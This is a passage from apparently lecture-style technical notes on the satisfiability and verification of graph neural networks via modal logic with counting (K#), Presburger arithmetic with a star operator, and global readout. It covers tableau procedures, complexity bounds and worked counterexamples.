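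K avoids this problem because a diamond only requires at least one successor. Adding a successor never makes a diamond false, so the tableau can add one for each diamond as long as each new successor satisfies the boxes. In K#, every additional successor changes the totals.

*A Modal Logic for Explaining some Graph Neural Networks* (Nunn and Schwarzentruber, 2023) gives the law that the example violates as $\#p + \#\neg p = \#q + \#\neg q$ and mentions that there are more complicated ones. For instance, $\#(p \wedge q)$ never exceeds $\#p$, and $\#(\#r \ge 2)$ never exceeds $\#(\#r \ge 1)$. One can count the successors in a way that makes all such laws hold automatically, without listing them.

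### Regions of successors

Let $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_d$ be the counted formulas at a vertex, leaving out those inside another count. A region is the set of successors that satisfy a given selection of these formulas and none of the others. Its code has one digit per formula, 1 for "satisfies" and 0 for "does not". With $d = 3$, the successors in region 001 satisfy $\psi_3$ but neither $\psi_1$ nor $\psi_2$. The regions correspond to the areas of a Venn diagram with one circle per formula, including the area outside all the circles.

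Every successor belongs to exactly one region. If $s_\rho$ is the number of successors in region $\rho$, then

$$\#\psi_i = \sum_{\rho\,:\,\rho_i = 1} s_\rho.$$

For three formulas, $\#\psi_2$ becomes $s_{010} + s_{011} + s_{110} + s_{111}$. The size of each region is independent of the others, except that a region must be empty if no vertex can satisfy its selection.

In the example, the counted formulas are $p$, $\neg p$, $q$ and $\neg q$, in that order. Of the 16 codes, 12 require a vertex to satisfy both a formula and its negation or neither of them. The other four are 1010, 1001, 0110 and 0101, and the formula becomes

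$$
\begin{aligned}
s_{1010} + s_{1001} &= 1 & \qquad s_{0110} + s_{0101} &= 1\\
s_{1010} + s_{0110} &= 1 & \qquad s_{1001} + s_{0101} &= 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The last equation gives $s_{1001} = s_{0101} = 0$. The first two then give $s_{1010} = s_{0110} = 1$, which contradicts the third, so the branch correctly closes.

Finding non-negative whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities is called integer linear programming, which is NP-complete. A solver for real numbers would not be enough, because it would solve $2\,\#p = 1$ by setting $\#p = 1/2$, and the number of successors must be whole.

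There is also a logic for reasoning about sets and their sizes. Its name is "quantifier-free fragment of Boolean algebra with Presburger arithmetic", or QFBAPA. Presburger arithmetic deals with whole numbers, addition and comparison, but does not allow multiplying two unknowns. Boolean algebra adds unions, intersections and complements of sets. Schwarzentruber gives the example

$$|\mathit{pianist} \cap \mathit{student}| + x \ge 5 \ \wedge\ \big(|\mathit{pianist}| \le 10 \ \vee\ |\mathit{student}| \le 10\big).$$

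The tableau for K# uses only a small part of QFBAPA. It treats each counted formula as a separate set, and only later steps detect that $p$ and $\neg p$ exclude each other. If a program instead encoded $\neg p$ as the complement of $p$ for a QFBAPA solver, the example would need only the sets $p$ and $q$, and four codes instead of 16.

### The procedure step by step

The procedure, which Schwarzentruber calls satK#, receives a set $\Gamma$ of formulas that must hold at one vertex. Like satK, it is non-deterministic.

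1. For each indicator $1_\varphi$ that is not inside a count, guess whether $\varphi$ is true. If so, add $\varphi$ to $\Gamma$ and replace the indicator with 1. If not, add $\neg\varphi$ and replace the indicator with 0.
2. Apply the Boolean rules of the tableau for K until none applies. Reject if $\Gamma$ contains a formula and its negation.
3. List the counted formulas $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_d$ in the inequalities in $\Gamma$.
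4. Guess a set $B$ of at most $2d \log_2(4d)$ regions, which will be the non-empty ones.
5. Replace each $\#\psi_i$ with the sum of the sizes $s_\rho$ for the regions $\rho$ in $B$ with $\rho_i = 1$, and require $s_\rho \ge 1$ for every region in $B$. Reject if the inequalities have no whole-number solution.
6. For each region $\rho$ in $B$, call satK# on the set that contains $\psi_i$ wherever $\rho_i = 1$ and $\neg\psi_i$ wherever $\rho_i = 0$.

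The run accepts if nothing rejects. If no counts remain in step 3, $B$ is empty and the vertex needs no successors. The search terminates because every recursive call has a smaller modal depth.

A formula that step 1 adds may contain further indicators, so an implementation must repeat the first two steps until no indicators remain. The recursive calls also often receive a negated inequality $\neg(\xi \ge 0)$, which the printed rules do not cover. Since $\xi$ is an integer, the implementation can rewrite the negated inequality as $-\xi - 1 \ge 0$.

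### A counterexample and a proof for the one-layer network

The claim about the one-layer network was that two successors with $x_1$ are enough for a yes, and the formula for a counterexample was

$$\#p_1 \ge 2 \ \wedge\ \#p_2 - \#p_1 \ge 0.$$

The counted formulas are $p_1$ and $p_2$, so $\#p_1 = s_{10} + s_{11}$ and $\#p_2 = s_{01} + s_{11}$. In the difference $\#p_2 - \#p_1$, the term $s_{11}$ cancels and leaves $s_{01} - s_{10}$. Here are four of the possible guesses for $B$:

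| Non-empty regions | First inequality | Second inequality | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $s_{10} \ge 2$ | $-s_{10} \ge 0$ | none |
| 01 | $0 \ge 2$ | $s_{01} \ge 0$ | none |
| 11 | $s_{11} \ge 2$ | $0 \ge 0$ | $s_{11} = 2$ |
| 10 and 01 | $s_{10} \ge 2$ | $s_{01} - s_{10} \ge 0$ | $s_{10} = s_{01} = 2$ |

For the third guess, the procedure calls itself on $\{p_1, p_2\}$, which contains no clashes or counts. The run accepts, and the counterexample is a root with two successors that both have $x_1$ and $x_2$. The network computes $\mathrm{truncReLU}(2 - 2) = 0$ at the root and returns "no", so the claim is false.

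The fourth guess leads to a counterexample with four successors. The procedure does not favour the smaller counterexample, but a program could have the solver minimise the total size of the regions.

The same steps can prove a property. In the robustness example, a vertex has at least three successors with only $x_1$ and at most two with only $x_2$, and the claim is that the network always answers yes. A counterexample would have to satisfy

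$$\#(p_1 \wedge \neg p_2) \ge 3 \ \wedge\ \#(\neg p_1 \wedge p_2) \le 2 \ \wedge\ \#p_2 - \#p_1 \ge 0.$$

With the counted formulas in the order $p_1 \wedge \neg p_2$, $\neg p_1 \wedge p_2$, $p_1$, $p_2$, only the regions 1010, 0101, 0011 and 0000 describe possible successors. If $B$ contains any other region, the recursive call for that region ends in a clash. Otherwise, with $s_r = 0$ for every region $r$ outside $B$, the inequalities require $3 \le s_{1010} \le s_{0101} \le 2$, which is impossible. Every run therefore rejects, so the answer is robust.

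### Why the guess comes before the solver

The procedure cannot skip the guess in step 4 by giving the solver all $2^d$ regions and then checking only those that are non-empty in its solution. Schwarzentruber leaves the reason as an exercise. For $\#p \ge 1 \wedge \#\neg p \ge 1$, the solver may return $s_{11} = 1$ with all other regions empty, since a single successor in region 11 satisfies both inequalities. The recursive call on $\{p, \neg p\}$ then clashes and the procedure rejects, although a vertex with one successor of each kind satisfies the formula. If the procedure guesses the regions first, another run can choose 10 and 01.

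The 2023 procedure of Nunn and Schwarzentruber also works, but it first tests every region for satisfiability with a recursive call, then sets the sizes of the unsatisfiable regions to 0 and runs the solver once. The linear program has $2^d$ variables, so this method needs exponential space. Their upper bound for K# was therefore EXPTIME$^{\text{NP}}$, which means exponential time with a subroutine that solves NP problems in one step.

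Schwarzentruber now writes that he and Nunn "forgot to use QFBAPA" in that paper. They already had the regions and built the model by copying, but they were missing the theorem that only a few regions have to be non-empty, which comes from work on QFBAPA and integer programming. By October 2025, Schwarzentruber's lecture notes included a version of the tableau that uses this theorem.

### How many regions are enough

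The theorem is the Carathéodory bound for integer cones, which Friedrich Eisenbrand and Gennady Shmonin proved in 2006. For K#, it implies that one can resize the regions so that all $d$ counts stay the same, at most $2d\log_2(4d)$ regions are non-empty, and no empty region gains a successor.

We can prove this with the pigeonhole principle. Suppose $n$ regions are non-empty. Choose some of them, take one successor from each, and record how many of these successors satisfy each of $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_d$. The record consists of $d$ numbers between 0 and $n$, so at most $(n+1)^d$ different records are possible. There are $2^n$ ways to choose the regions, so if $2^n > (n+1)^d$, two different choices $A$ and $C$ must give the same record.

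Regions in both $A$ and $C$ contribute equally to both records, so we can leave them out. At least one of the two remaining sets still contains a region, and we may assume it is the one from $A$. Let $\lambda$ be the size of its smallest region. We remove $\lambda$ successors from each region left in $A$ and add $\lambda$ successors to each region left in $C$. This leaves every count unchanged and empties at least one region.

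For example, suppose $s_{10} = 2$, $s_{01} = 3$ and $s_{11} = 1$, so $\#\psi_1 = 3$ and $\#\psi_2 = 4$. One successor from region 10 and one from region 01 together have the same record, (1, 1), as a single successor from region 11. With $\lambda = 2$, the new sizes are $s_{10} = 0$, $s_{01} = 1$ and $s_{11} = 3$. The counts are still 3 and 4, but one fewer region is non-empty.

We can repeat this as long as $2^n > (n+1)^d$. It remains to show that the inequality holds whenever $n > 2d\log_2(4d)$. Let $x = n/(2d)$, so that $\log_2(4d) < x$. Since $n + 1 \le 2n = 4dx$,

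$$\log_2(n+1) \ \le\ \log_2(4d) + \log_2 x \ <\ x + x \ =\ \frac{n}{d}.$$

Multiplying by $d$ gives $(n+1)^d < 2^n$, as required.

The table compares the total number of regions with the bound. The last column gives the largest $n$ with $2^n \le (n+1)^d$, where the pigeonhole argument stops.

| Counted formulas $d$ | All regions $2^d$ | Bound $2d\log_2(4d)$ | Pigeonhole argument stops by |
|---|---|---|---|
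| 3 | 8 | 21.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 43.2 | 22 |
| 6 | 64 | 55.0 | 29 |
| 10 | 1024 | 106.4 | 59 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 252.9 | 143 |

For $d = 3$ the bound does not help, because there are only eight regions. It first helps at $d = 6$, where it rules out guesses with more than 55 of the 64 regions. A program that used the values in the last column instead could rule out guesses from $d = 5$ onwards.

The general theorem is about sums of whole-number multiples of vectors with $d$ entries. If no entry is larger than $M$ in absolute value, any such sum can be written using at most $2d\log_2(4dM)$ of the vectors. Carathéodory's original theorem allows real multiples and needs only $d$ vectors. Whole-number multiples can require more than $d$. For example, with $d = 1$ and the vectors 2 and 3, we can write 5 as $2.5 \times 2$ using real multiples, but with whole-number multiples we need both vectors,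 as $2 + 3$.

The bound has to depend somewhat on $M$. Eisenbrand (2017), in *The Support of Integer Optimal Solutions*, explains that one cannot expect a bound in terms of the number of equations alone, because one could then solve integer programs with any fixed number of equations in polynomial time by trying every small set of variables. For regions, every entry is 0 or 1, so $M = 1$ and it disappears from the formula.

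### Copying out the graph

When a run accepts, each recursive call for a region $\rho$ has found a graph whose top vertex satisfies the region's selection. The full graph contains $s_\rho$ copies of that graph for each region $\rho$ in $B$, plus a root with an edge to the top vertex of each copy. Propositions in $\Gamma$ are true at the root, and any proposition that $\Gamma$ leaves open can be false.

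The two-layer network from the previous section shows why whole graphs have to be copied, not just single vertices. Its formula is $\#\psi \ge 2$, where $\psi$ stands for $\#p_1 - \#p_2 \ge 1$. A counterexample to the claim that the network accepts only vertices that have a successor with $x_1$ satisfies $\#\psi \ge 2 \wedge \#p_1 \le 0$.

| Vertex | Formulas that must hold | Counted formulas | Region and size |
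|---|---|---|---|
| Root | $\#\psi \ge 2$, $\#p_1 \le 0$ | $\psi$, $p_1$ | 10, size 2 |
| Middle | $\#p_1 - \#p_2 \ge 1$, $\neg p_1$ | $p_1$, $p_2$ | 10, size 1 |
| Bottom | $p_1$, $\neg p_2$ | none | none |

The root needs two copies of the middle vertex, but the procedure examines that vertex only once. Copying the middle vertex and its successor gives a tree with $1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$ vertices. The first layer outputs 1 at both middle vertices, so the second layer computes $\mathrm{truncReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$ at the root and the network accepts. No successor of the root has $x_1$, so the claim is false.

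A directed graph can use fewer copies. K# formulas only describe what can be reached by following edges forward, so both middle vertices can point to the same bottom vertex, which reduces the graph to four vertices. The middle vertices must stay separate because the formulas at the root count them.

### Why the procedure is correct

For the first direction, suppose a run accepts. By induction on modal depth, every region in $B$ has a graph that satisfies its selection, and we build the full graph as above. As in the proof for K, adding the root changes nothing inside the copies. A successor from region $\rho$ satisfies $\psi_i$ exactly when $\rho_i = 1$, so the number of successors that satisfy $\psi_i$ is the sum that replaced $\#\psi_i$ in step 5. The solver's sizes satisfy the inequalities, so the inequalities are true at the root. The other formulas in $\Gamma$ are also true there, as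 in the proof for K.

For the other direction, suppose $\Gamma$ is true at a vertex $u$ of some graph. The procedure can guess every indicator and every disjunction according to what is true at $u$. Let $B_0$ be the set of regions that contain at least one successor of $u$. The Carathéodory bound gives a small subset $B$ of $B_0$, and sizes for its regions that leave every count unchanged, so the solver finds a solution for $B$. The recursive calls can accept because each region in $B$ contains a successor of $u$ and is therefore satisfiable. This step could fail if the bound made an empty region non-empty, since that region might be unsatisfiable.

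### Why polynomial memory is enough

The procedure needs memory for $\Gamma$, the codes of the regions in $B$, and their sizes. With 20 counted formulas, $B$ contains at most 252 codes of 20 bits each, or 5040 bits in total. The linear program is also small, and polynomial memory is enough to solve it because integer linear programming is in NP.

The sizes themselves can be exponential. Let $a_i$ be short for $q_0 \vee \dots \vee q_{i-1}$, and consider the formula

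$$\#q_0 \ge 1 \ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{i=1}^{20} \#(q_i \wedge \neg a_i) = \#a_i.$$

Each equation requires as many new successors as there already are, so the number doubles 20 times to at least $2^{20}$ (1,048,576). But 21 regions are enough, one for each $q_i$ on its own. The procedure stores the largest region size, $2^{19}$, in 20 bits and makes 21 recursive calls.

This formula is also a counterexample to a step in the 2023 paper, where Nunn and Schwarzentruber argued that quadratically many successors are always enough if inequalities only compare one count with another, without sums or multiples. The formula has this form because $\#q_0 \ge 1$ means $\#q_0 > \#\bot$, where $\bot$ is always false. Their conclusion that such formulas need only polynomial memory is still correct, since it holds for all of K#.

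Step 5 handles every relation between successors, so the recursive calls in step 6 do not depend on one another. The procedure can therefore reuse its memory as satK does, which puts satisfiability for K# in PSPACE. The problem is also PSPACE-hard because K# contains K.

Nunn and colleagues had already proved in 2024 that the problem is PSPACE-complete, but without a tableau of this kind. They translated K# into Extended Modal Logic, for which Stéphane Demri and Denis Lugiez had given a polynomial-space procedure in 2010. That logic has no indicators, so the translation replaces $1_\chi$ with the count of a new proposition $p_\chi$ and requires

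$$(\chi \to \#p_\chi = 1) \ \wedge\ (\neg\chi \to \#p_\chi = 0).$$

This can add a successor that the original graph does not have. The formula $\#\top = 0 \wedge 1_p \ge 1$ describes a vertex that has $p$ but no successors, and the replacement alone would make it unsatisfiable. One fix is to mark the added successors with another new proposition and exclude them from all other counts. The tableau avoids the problem because it guesses the value of each indicator directly.

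### What a program would have to do

The Carathéodory bound saves memory but hardly any time. With six counted formulas, there are still almost $2^{64}$ (about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$) possible guesses for $B$ at a single vertex. The 2023 procedure would test each of the 64 regions once and then solve one linear program with at most 64 variables. For small $d$, it is probably the better choice in practice, even though it needs exponential memory in general.

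Some formulas have few regions from the start. If the counted formulas exclude one another, as "carbon" and "hydrogen" do for the atoms in a molecule, there are at most $d + 1$ possible regions. If the user only cares about graphs with at most four successors per vertex, at most four regions can be non-empty.

Nunn and Schwarzentruber suggested two further ways to speed up the search. A solver for propositional logic could find the useful combinations of guesses in the first two steps. An implementation could also start with a relaxed linear program, which allows fractions and is much easier to solve. If the relaxed program has no solution, the branch can close at once.

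As of August 2026, Schwarzentruber's lecture notes still list an "efficient implementation" and a "nice proof system" as open questions. One difficulty for a proof system is that step 5 rejects without giving a reason another program could check. When the inequalities have no solution even in fractions, as in the robustness example, a Farkas certificate is enough. But $2\,\#p - 2\,\#q = 1$ has solutions in fractions and none in whole numbers, since whole numbers make the left side even. A proof system would need more rules for such cases, such as one that rounds bounds to whole numbers.

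*On Counting Graphs for Modal Logic with Counting* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a program that samples random graphs and trees and estimates the proportion in which a K# formula is true. Sampling can find a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists, so the program does not decide satisfiability.

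## ReLU with unbounded numbers: formulas with a star

The tableau for K# relies on truncated ReLU having only finitely many possible outputs, which lets it handle a sum over successors by counting how many successors have each value. Ordinary ReLU has no upper limit. A layer that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{agg}(1))$ gives each vertex its number of successors, which can be any whole number, and the next layer can add these numbers up. The numbers here are exact and unbounded, whereas fixed-width arithmetic would make the set of values finite again. The input features are still 0 or 1.

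### Counting grandchildren

Consider the property "at least as many red grandchildren as blue ones", where a grandchild is a successor of a successor. A ReLU network can compute it in three layers:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r &= \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{agg}(\mathit{red})), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{agg}(\mathit{blue}))\\
d &= \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{agg}(b) - \mathrm{agg}(r))\\
y &= \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - d)
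\end{aligned}
$$

Each vertex first counts its red and blue successors. The second layer adds these counts over each vertex's successors and computes the surplus of blue over red. Then $y$ is 1 if there is no surplus and 0 otherwise. The network counts a grandchild once for every successor that leads to it, so it compares numbers of two-step paths.

K# can express $\#\mathit{red} \ge \#\mathit{blue}$ because both counts belong to the same vertex. For grandchildren, the total would be

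$$1 \cdot \#(\#\mathit{red} = 1) + 2 \cdot \#(\#\mathit{red} = 2) + 3 \cdot \#(\#\mathit{red} = 3) + \dots$$

and this sum never ends. To prove that no cleverer formula exists, Benedikt and colleagues use a tree whose root has two successors, $v_1$ and $v_2$. The vertex $v_1$ has $n$ red successors and $v_2$ has $m$ blue ones. The property is true at the root for $m = n$ and false for $m = n + 1$.

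Every K# formula has an equivalent truncated-ReLU network with integer weights, so it is enough to show that such a network has the same output on both trees when $n$ is large. The blue leaves all have the same values, so the input to an activation function at $v_2$ has the form $p + mq$, where $q$ is the contribution of one leaf and $p$ is everything else. For all large $m$, the output is 1 if $q$ is positive and 0 if $q$ is negative. If $q = 0$, then $m$ has no effect. The network has finitely many layers and features, and $p$ and $q$ have finitely many possible values, so a single $n$ is large enough for all of them. Then $v_2$ has the same values in both trees, and so does the root. Benedikt and colleagues state the result for "the same number of" grandchildren, but the same pair of trees works for "at least as many".

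Benedikt and colleagues describe the possible values of a ReLU network directly in arithmetic. They leave open the question of finding an exact logical counterpart of ReLU networks, which verification does not require.

### The star

Formulas of existential Presburger arithmetic combine linear inequalities between integer variables using "and", "or" and "there exists". In 2019, Christoph Haase and Georg Zetzsche studied an extension with one more operator, the star. If $\varphi$ is a formula about vectors, then $\varphi^*$ is true of a vector exactly when it is a sum of finitely many vectors that satisfy $\varphi$. The same vector may occur several times in the sum, and the empty sum is the zero vector.

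For example, if $\varphi$ allows only $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$, then $\varphi^*$ is true of $(4,2)$, because

$$(4,2) = (1,1) + (1,1) + (2,0).$$

It is false of $(4,3)$. Reaching 3 in the second entry takes three copies of $(1,1)$. The first entry is then 3, and adding copies of $(2,0)$ cannot raise it by exactly 1.

This matches what a vertex receives from its successors. If $\varphi$ describes the vectors that one successor can have, $\varphi^*$ describes the possible sums over any finite number of successors. The star has to apply to the whole vector. With a separate star for each entry, we could get $4$ as $1+1+2$ and, independently, $3$ as $1+1+1$, and would wrongly accept $(4,3)$.

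### Encoding a layer

As before, an equation $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is a disjunction of two linear cases, one for when the ReLU is active and one for when it is inactive. Aggregation takes more care because a vertex sums over the same successors at every layer. Suppose the first layer copies a feature $x$ into $h$. The sum of $h$ in the second layer must then equal the sum of $x$ in the first, but a formula with separate stars for $x$ and $h$ would allow $x$ to sum to 3 and $h$ to 5. Benedikt and colleagues therefore join a vertex's vectors from layers 0 to $\ell$ into one long vector, its history, and apply a single star to the histories of the successors.

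Let $x_0, \dots, x_\ell$ be the history of a vertex, and let $y_0, \dots, y_{\ell-1}$ be the sums of its successors' vectors at each layer. With the weights named as in the definition of a GNN, the formula for possible histories is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\varphi_\ell(x_0, \dots, x_\ell) \ =\ \exists y_0 \dots y_{\ell-1}\ \Big[\ &\varphi_0(x_0) \ \wedge\ \varphi_{\ell-1}^*(y_0, \dots, y_{\ell-1})\\
&\wedge\ \bigwedge_{t=1}^{\ell} x_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_t x_{t-1} + B_t y_{t-1} + b_t)\ \Big].
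\end{aligned}
$$

The formula $\varphi_0$ requires each input feature to be 0 or 1. The length of $\varphi_\ell$ stays polynomial because $\varphi_{\ell-1}$ occurs in it only once. The nesting depth of the stars equals the number of layers in the network.

Fractional weights need scaling, as they did for K#. Benedikt and colleagues multiply all values by just $D$, the common denominator of the weights, so with several layers the formula can leave out histories that occur. Multiplying by $D^L$ for $L$ layers fixes this for ReLU. The new factor has about $L$ times as many digits as $D$, so the formula is still short.

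### From a sum back to a graph

To test a claim about the grandchildren network, suppose we only care about vertices whose successors each have exactly two successors, one red and the other red or blue. The pair $(r, b)$ at each successor is then $(1,1)$ or $(2,0)$. Conditions on every successor, such as this one, go inside the star.

Someone claims that if the network accepts such a vertex and the vertex has four red grandchildren, then it has at most one blue grandchild. Writing $s_r$ and $s_b$ for the sums of $r$ and $b$ over the successors, a counterexample has to satisfy

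$$\varphi^*(s_r, s_b) \ \wedge\ s_r = 4 \ \wedge\ s_b \ge 2 \ \wedge\ s_b \le s_r.$$

One solution is $(4,2)$. It splits into two copies of $(1,1)$ and one of $(2,0)$, so the root gets three successors. Two of them have one red and one blue successor each, and the third has two red ones. The resulting tree has $1 + 3 + 6 = 10$ vertices. The network computes $d = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 4) = 0$ and $y = 1$, so it accepts the root and the claim is false.

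As in the K# example, the root's successors can share successors. Here they share two red vertices and one blue one, which reduces the graph to seven vertices. The root then has only two red grandchildren, although the network still counts four paths to them. A user who wants four different red grandchildren needs to ask for a tree.

The solution $(4,2)$ does not include the number of successors. In this example the split is unique, but if $(2,2)$ were also allowed, $(2,2) + (2,0)$ would give the same total with two successors. To count the successors, one adds a vector entry that is 1 at every successor.

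The construction works for any number of layers. Each summand is the history of a vertex in some graph, and we join these graphs under a new root, as we do for K and K#.

### Why the numbers can become enormous

Haase and Zetzsche proved that satisfiability for star formulas is NEXPTIME-complete, and NP-complete if the nesting depth of stars is fixed. Because the encoding has polynomial length, the search for a counterexample to a ReLU GNN on directed graphs is in NEXPTIME, and in NP if the number of layers is fixed. Benedikt and colleagues proved these bounds for every piecewise linear activation function.

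A small construction shows how quickly the numbers can grow. Suppose a formula allows only one value, $N$. We use it to describe two kinds of successor, with the vectors $(1, N, 0, 0)$ for an ordinary one and $(0, 0, N, 1)$ for a marked one. With $k$ ordinary successors and one marked successor, the sum is

$$(k,\ kN,\ N,\ 1).$$

If we require the last entry to be 1 and the first to equal the third, then $k = N$ and the second entry is $N^2$. The new formula contains the old one only once, so each squaring adds one star and a fixed amount of text. Starting from 2, the values are 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and ten stars give $2^{1024}$, which has 309 decimal digits. The number of digits doubles with every star, so writing down the sizes can take exponential time, whereas in K# polynomially many digits were always enough.

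For the lower bound, Benedikt and colleagues turn star formulas into networks. On integers, the expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - a \cdot x)\big)$$

is 1 if $a \cdot x \ge c$ and 0 otherwise, because a false inequality misses by at least 1. A star becomes an aggregation. The network must also make sure that every successor satisfies the formula under the star, so each successor sends a 1 if it passes the test, and the vertex compares the number of passes with its number of successors.

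Two stars next to each other would need two separate groups of successors. One can merge them first, since $\varphi^*(x) \wedge \psi^*(y)$ is equivalent to a single star over the condition

$$(x = 0 \vee \varphi(x)) \ \wedge\ (y = 0 \vee \psi(y)).$$

For a fixed number of layers, a reduction from 3-SAT like the one for feed-forward networks proves NP-hardness using a single vertex and no edges.

### Why undirected graphs make the problem undecidable

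On an undirected graph, information can travel from the root to a neighbour and back. With ReLU, this is enough to multiply two unknown numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that Hilbert's tenth problem has a negative answer, so no algorithm can decide whether a system of equations of the forms $a = 1$, $a = b + c$ and $a = b \cdot c$ has a solution in natural numbers. For each such system, Benedikt and colleagues build a network that accepts some vertex exactly when the system has a solution.

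The root represents each unknown by the number of its neighbours with a given colour. ReLU tests can check $a = 1$ and $a = b + c$ directly. For $a = b \cdot c$ the network uses two more colours, which we can call "marked" and "extra", and checks three things:

1. Every marked neighbour of the root has exactly $b$ extra neighbours, and every other neighbour has none.
2. The root has exactly $c$ marked neighbours.
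3. The numbers of extra vertices, added up over the root's neighbours, come to $a$.

In the check of $6 = 2 \cdot 3$, the root has three marked neighbours, each with two extra neighbours, and the sum is $2 + 2 + 2 = 6$. Only the first step needs an undirected edge, because a neighbour has to learn the root's value of $b$ to compare it with its own count.

A neighbour of the root could also be connected to a second "root" with different numbers. The network prevents this by requiring that exactly one vertex next to each neighbour of the root has a non-zero number for some unknown. The root already has one, so no other vertex next to that neighbour can.

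With directed edges and sums over successors only, a successor cannot see the root's numbers. Truncated ReLU also avoids the difficulty, even on undirected graphs. The root's possible values are then finite in number, and a search can guess them and pass them on to the neighbours. The results of Benedikt and colleagues for networks without a global readout are:

| Graphs and layers | Truncated ReLU | ReLU |
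|---|---|---|
| Directed, sums over successors | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| The same, fixed number of layers | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Undirected | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Undirected, fixed number of layers | NP-complete | undecidable with 20 layers |

The network for Hilbert's tenth problem always has 20 layers, whatever the equations, so limiting the depth does not restore decidability in general. Using directed graphs does not restore it either if the network may sum over predecessors as well as successors, a case the 2024 conference version left open.

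Although the problem is undecidable, a program can still find a counterexample, if there is one, by running the network on all finite graphs one after another. However, no program can recognise every property that holds. Limiting the number of neighbours makes the problem decidable again, because only finitely many neighbourhoods can then influence the output of a network with a given number of layers.

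A related question is whether the network can accept every vertex of some graph at once. For ReLU this is undecidable on undirected graphs too, and its decidability is still open on directed graphs when the network sums only over successors.

### What a tableau for star formulas would need

Benedikt and colleagues give neither a tableau calculus nor a program for star formulas. They mention verification tools under development that would pass the problem to existing solvers. The tableau chapters in Schwarzentruber's August 2026 lecture notes cover K and K#.

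Most of the rules for such a tableau already exist. "And" and "or" work as before, each ReLU splits a branch in two, and an integer solver can handle the linear constraints. The obvious rule for $\varphi^*(v)$ also splits the branch in two. One branch has $v = 0$, and the other has $v = u + v'$ with $\varphi(u)$ and $\varphi^*(v')$, which creates one successor. A search that extends every open branch in turn will find any counterexample this way.

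But the rule is too weak for proofs. In the example where every successor has $(1,1)$ or $(2,0)$, the network always accepts the root, because no successor has more blue than red. A counterexample would need $s_b > s_r$. Subtracting $(1,1)$ or $(2,0)$ still leaves the blue total larger than the red total, and nothing limits the size of the totals, so one branch goes on forever.

We can close the branch by treating the numbers of copies as unknowns. With $n_1$ copies of $(1,1)$ and $n_2$ copies of $(2,0)$, the totals are $s_r = n_1 + 2n_2$ and $s_b = n_1$. Then $s_b - s_r = -2n_2$, which is never positive.

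The decidability proof in the conference version by Benedikt and colleagues extends this idea to infinite sets of successor vectors. It describes them by semi-linear sets, which are finite unions of sets that each consist of a starting vector plus any whole-number multiples of certain other vectors. Applying a linear map, ReLU or a star to a semi-linear set gives another semi-linear set with a computable description. One can therefore eliminate the stars layer by layer and give the solver ordinary linear constraints. The proof does not bound the size of these descriptions, and a practical verifier would have to keep them small.

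## Networks that also sum over the whole graph

Many GNNs let every vertex see the whole graph, not just its own surroundings. They do this with a global readout, which adds up the values of all vertices and gives each vertex the total. It is especially useful for questions about a graph as a whole, such as whether a molecule is toxic. With a third weight matrix $C_t$, the update becomes

$$x_u^{(t)} = \alpha\Big(A_t\, x_u^{(t-1)} + B_t \sum_{v\,:\,u \to v} x_v^{(t-1)} + C_t \sum_{v \in V} x_v^{(t-1)} + b_t\Big)$$

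where $V$ is the set of all vertices. The last sum includes $u$ itself and vertices that no path from $u$ reaches.

Readout hardly changes the amount of computation needed to run a network. One can even replace it with ordinary aggregation over a second kind of edge that joins every vertex to every vertex. But a verifier would then have to ensure that these edges join every pair of vertices in the graph it is building, which makes verification much harder.

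### Why trees are no longer enough

The tableaux in the earlier sections build trees and discard each successor after processing it. This works because unrolling a graph into a tree does not change what a network without readout computes at the root. With readout, unrolling can change the result, because it copies vertices and each copy adds to the sum over the graph.

Suppose each vertex has a feature $x$ that is 1 if the vertex is marked and 0 otherwise, and a network computes

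$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{agg}_\forall(x) - \mathrm{agg}(x)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{agg}_\forall$ is the sum over all vertices. The output is the number of marked vertices that are not successors. Someone claims that $y \ge 1$ at every marked vertex, since the vertex itself is marked. This is true in every tree, where no vertex is its own successor. But if a graph consists of one marked vertex with an edge to itself, both sums are 1 and $y = 0$. A tableau that builds only trees would close every branch and "prove" a false claim.

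Readout can also force two branches to share a vertex. Suppose the root has two successors, each of which needs a marked successor, but the readout allows only one marked vertex in the whole graph. Both successors must then point to the same marked vertex, so the tableau has to keep that vertex after finishing the first branch. Guessing the readout totals at the start and keeping running sums would handle the arithmetic, but the search would still find only trees.

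### The logic qL

Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues give a different procedure for quantized networks on directed graphs in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025, presented at the KR conference in 2026). Their logic, qL, has the same expressions as the tableau for quantized GNNs, plus $\mathrm{agg}_\forall(\vartheta)$, the sum of an expression $\vartheta$ over all vertices.

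A formula is a single inequality $\vartheta \ge k$. This form is enough to express "not", "or" and the modal operators if the activation function is ReLU and the values are whole numbers.

| Formula | As one inequality |
|---|---|
| $\neg(\vartheta \ge 0)$ | $-\vartheta - 1 \ge 0$ |
| $\vartheta_1 \ge 0 \,\vee\, \vartheta_2 \ge 0$ | $\vartheta_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(\vartheta_2 - \vartheta_1) \ge 0$ |
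| $\Box(\vartheta \ge 0)$ | $\mathrm{agg}(-\mathrm{ReLU}(-\vartheta)) \ge 0$ |
| $\Diamond^{\ge k}(\vartheta \ge 0)$ | $\mathrm{agg}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\vartheta + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\vartheta)) - k \ge 0$ |

For "or", the left side is the larger of the two values. For the box, the left side is the sum of only the negative values, so one failing successor makes it negative. In the last row, each successor with $\vartheta \ge 0$ contributes 1 and the others contribute 0. This calculation fails if $\vartheta$ is the largest number in the set, because $\vartheta + 1$ then overflows. Using $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-\vartheta))$ inside the aggregation avoids the overflow.

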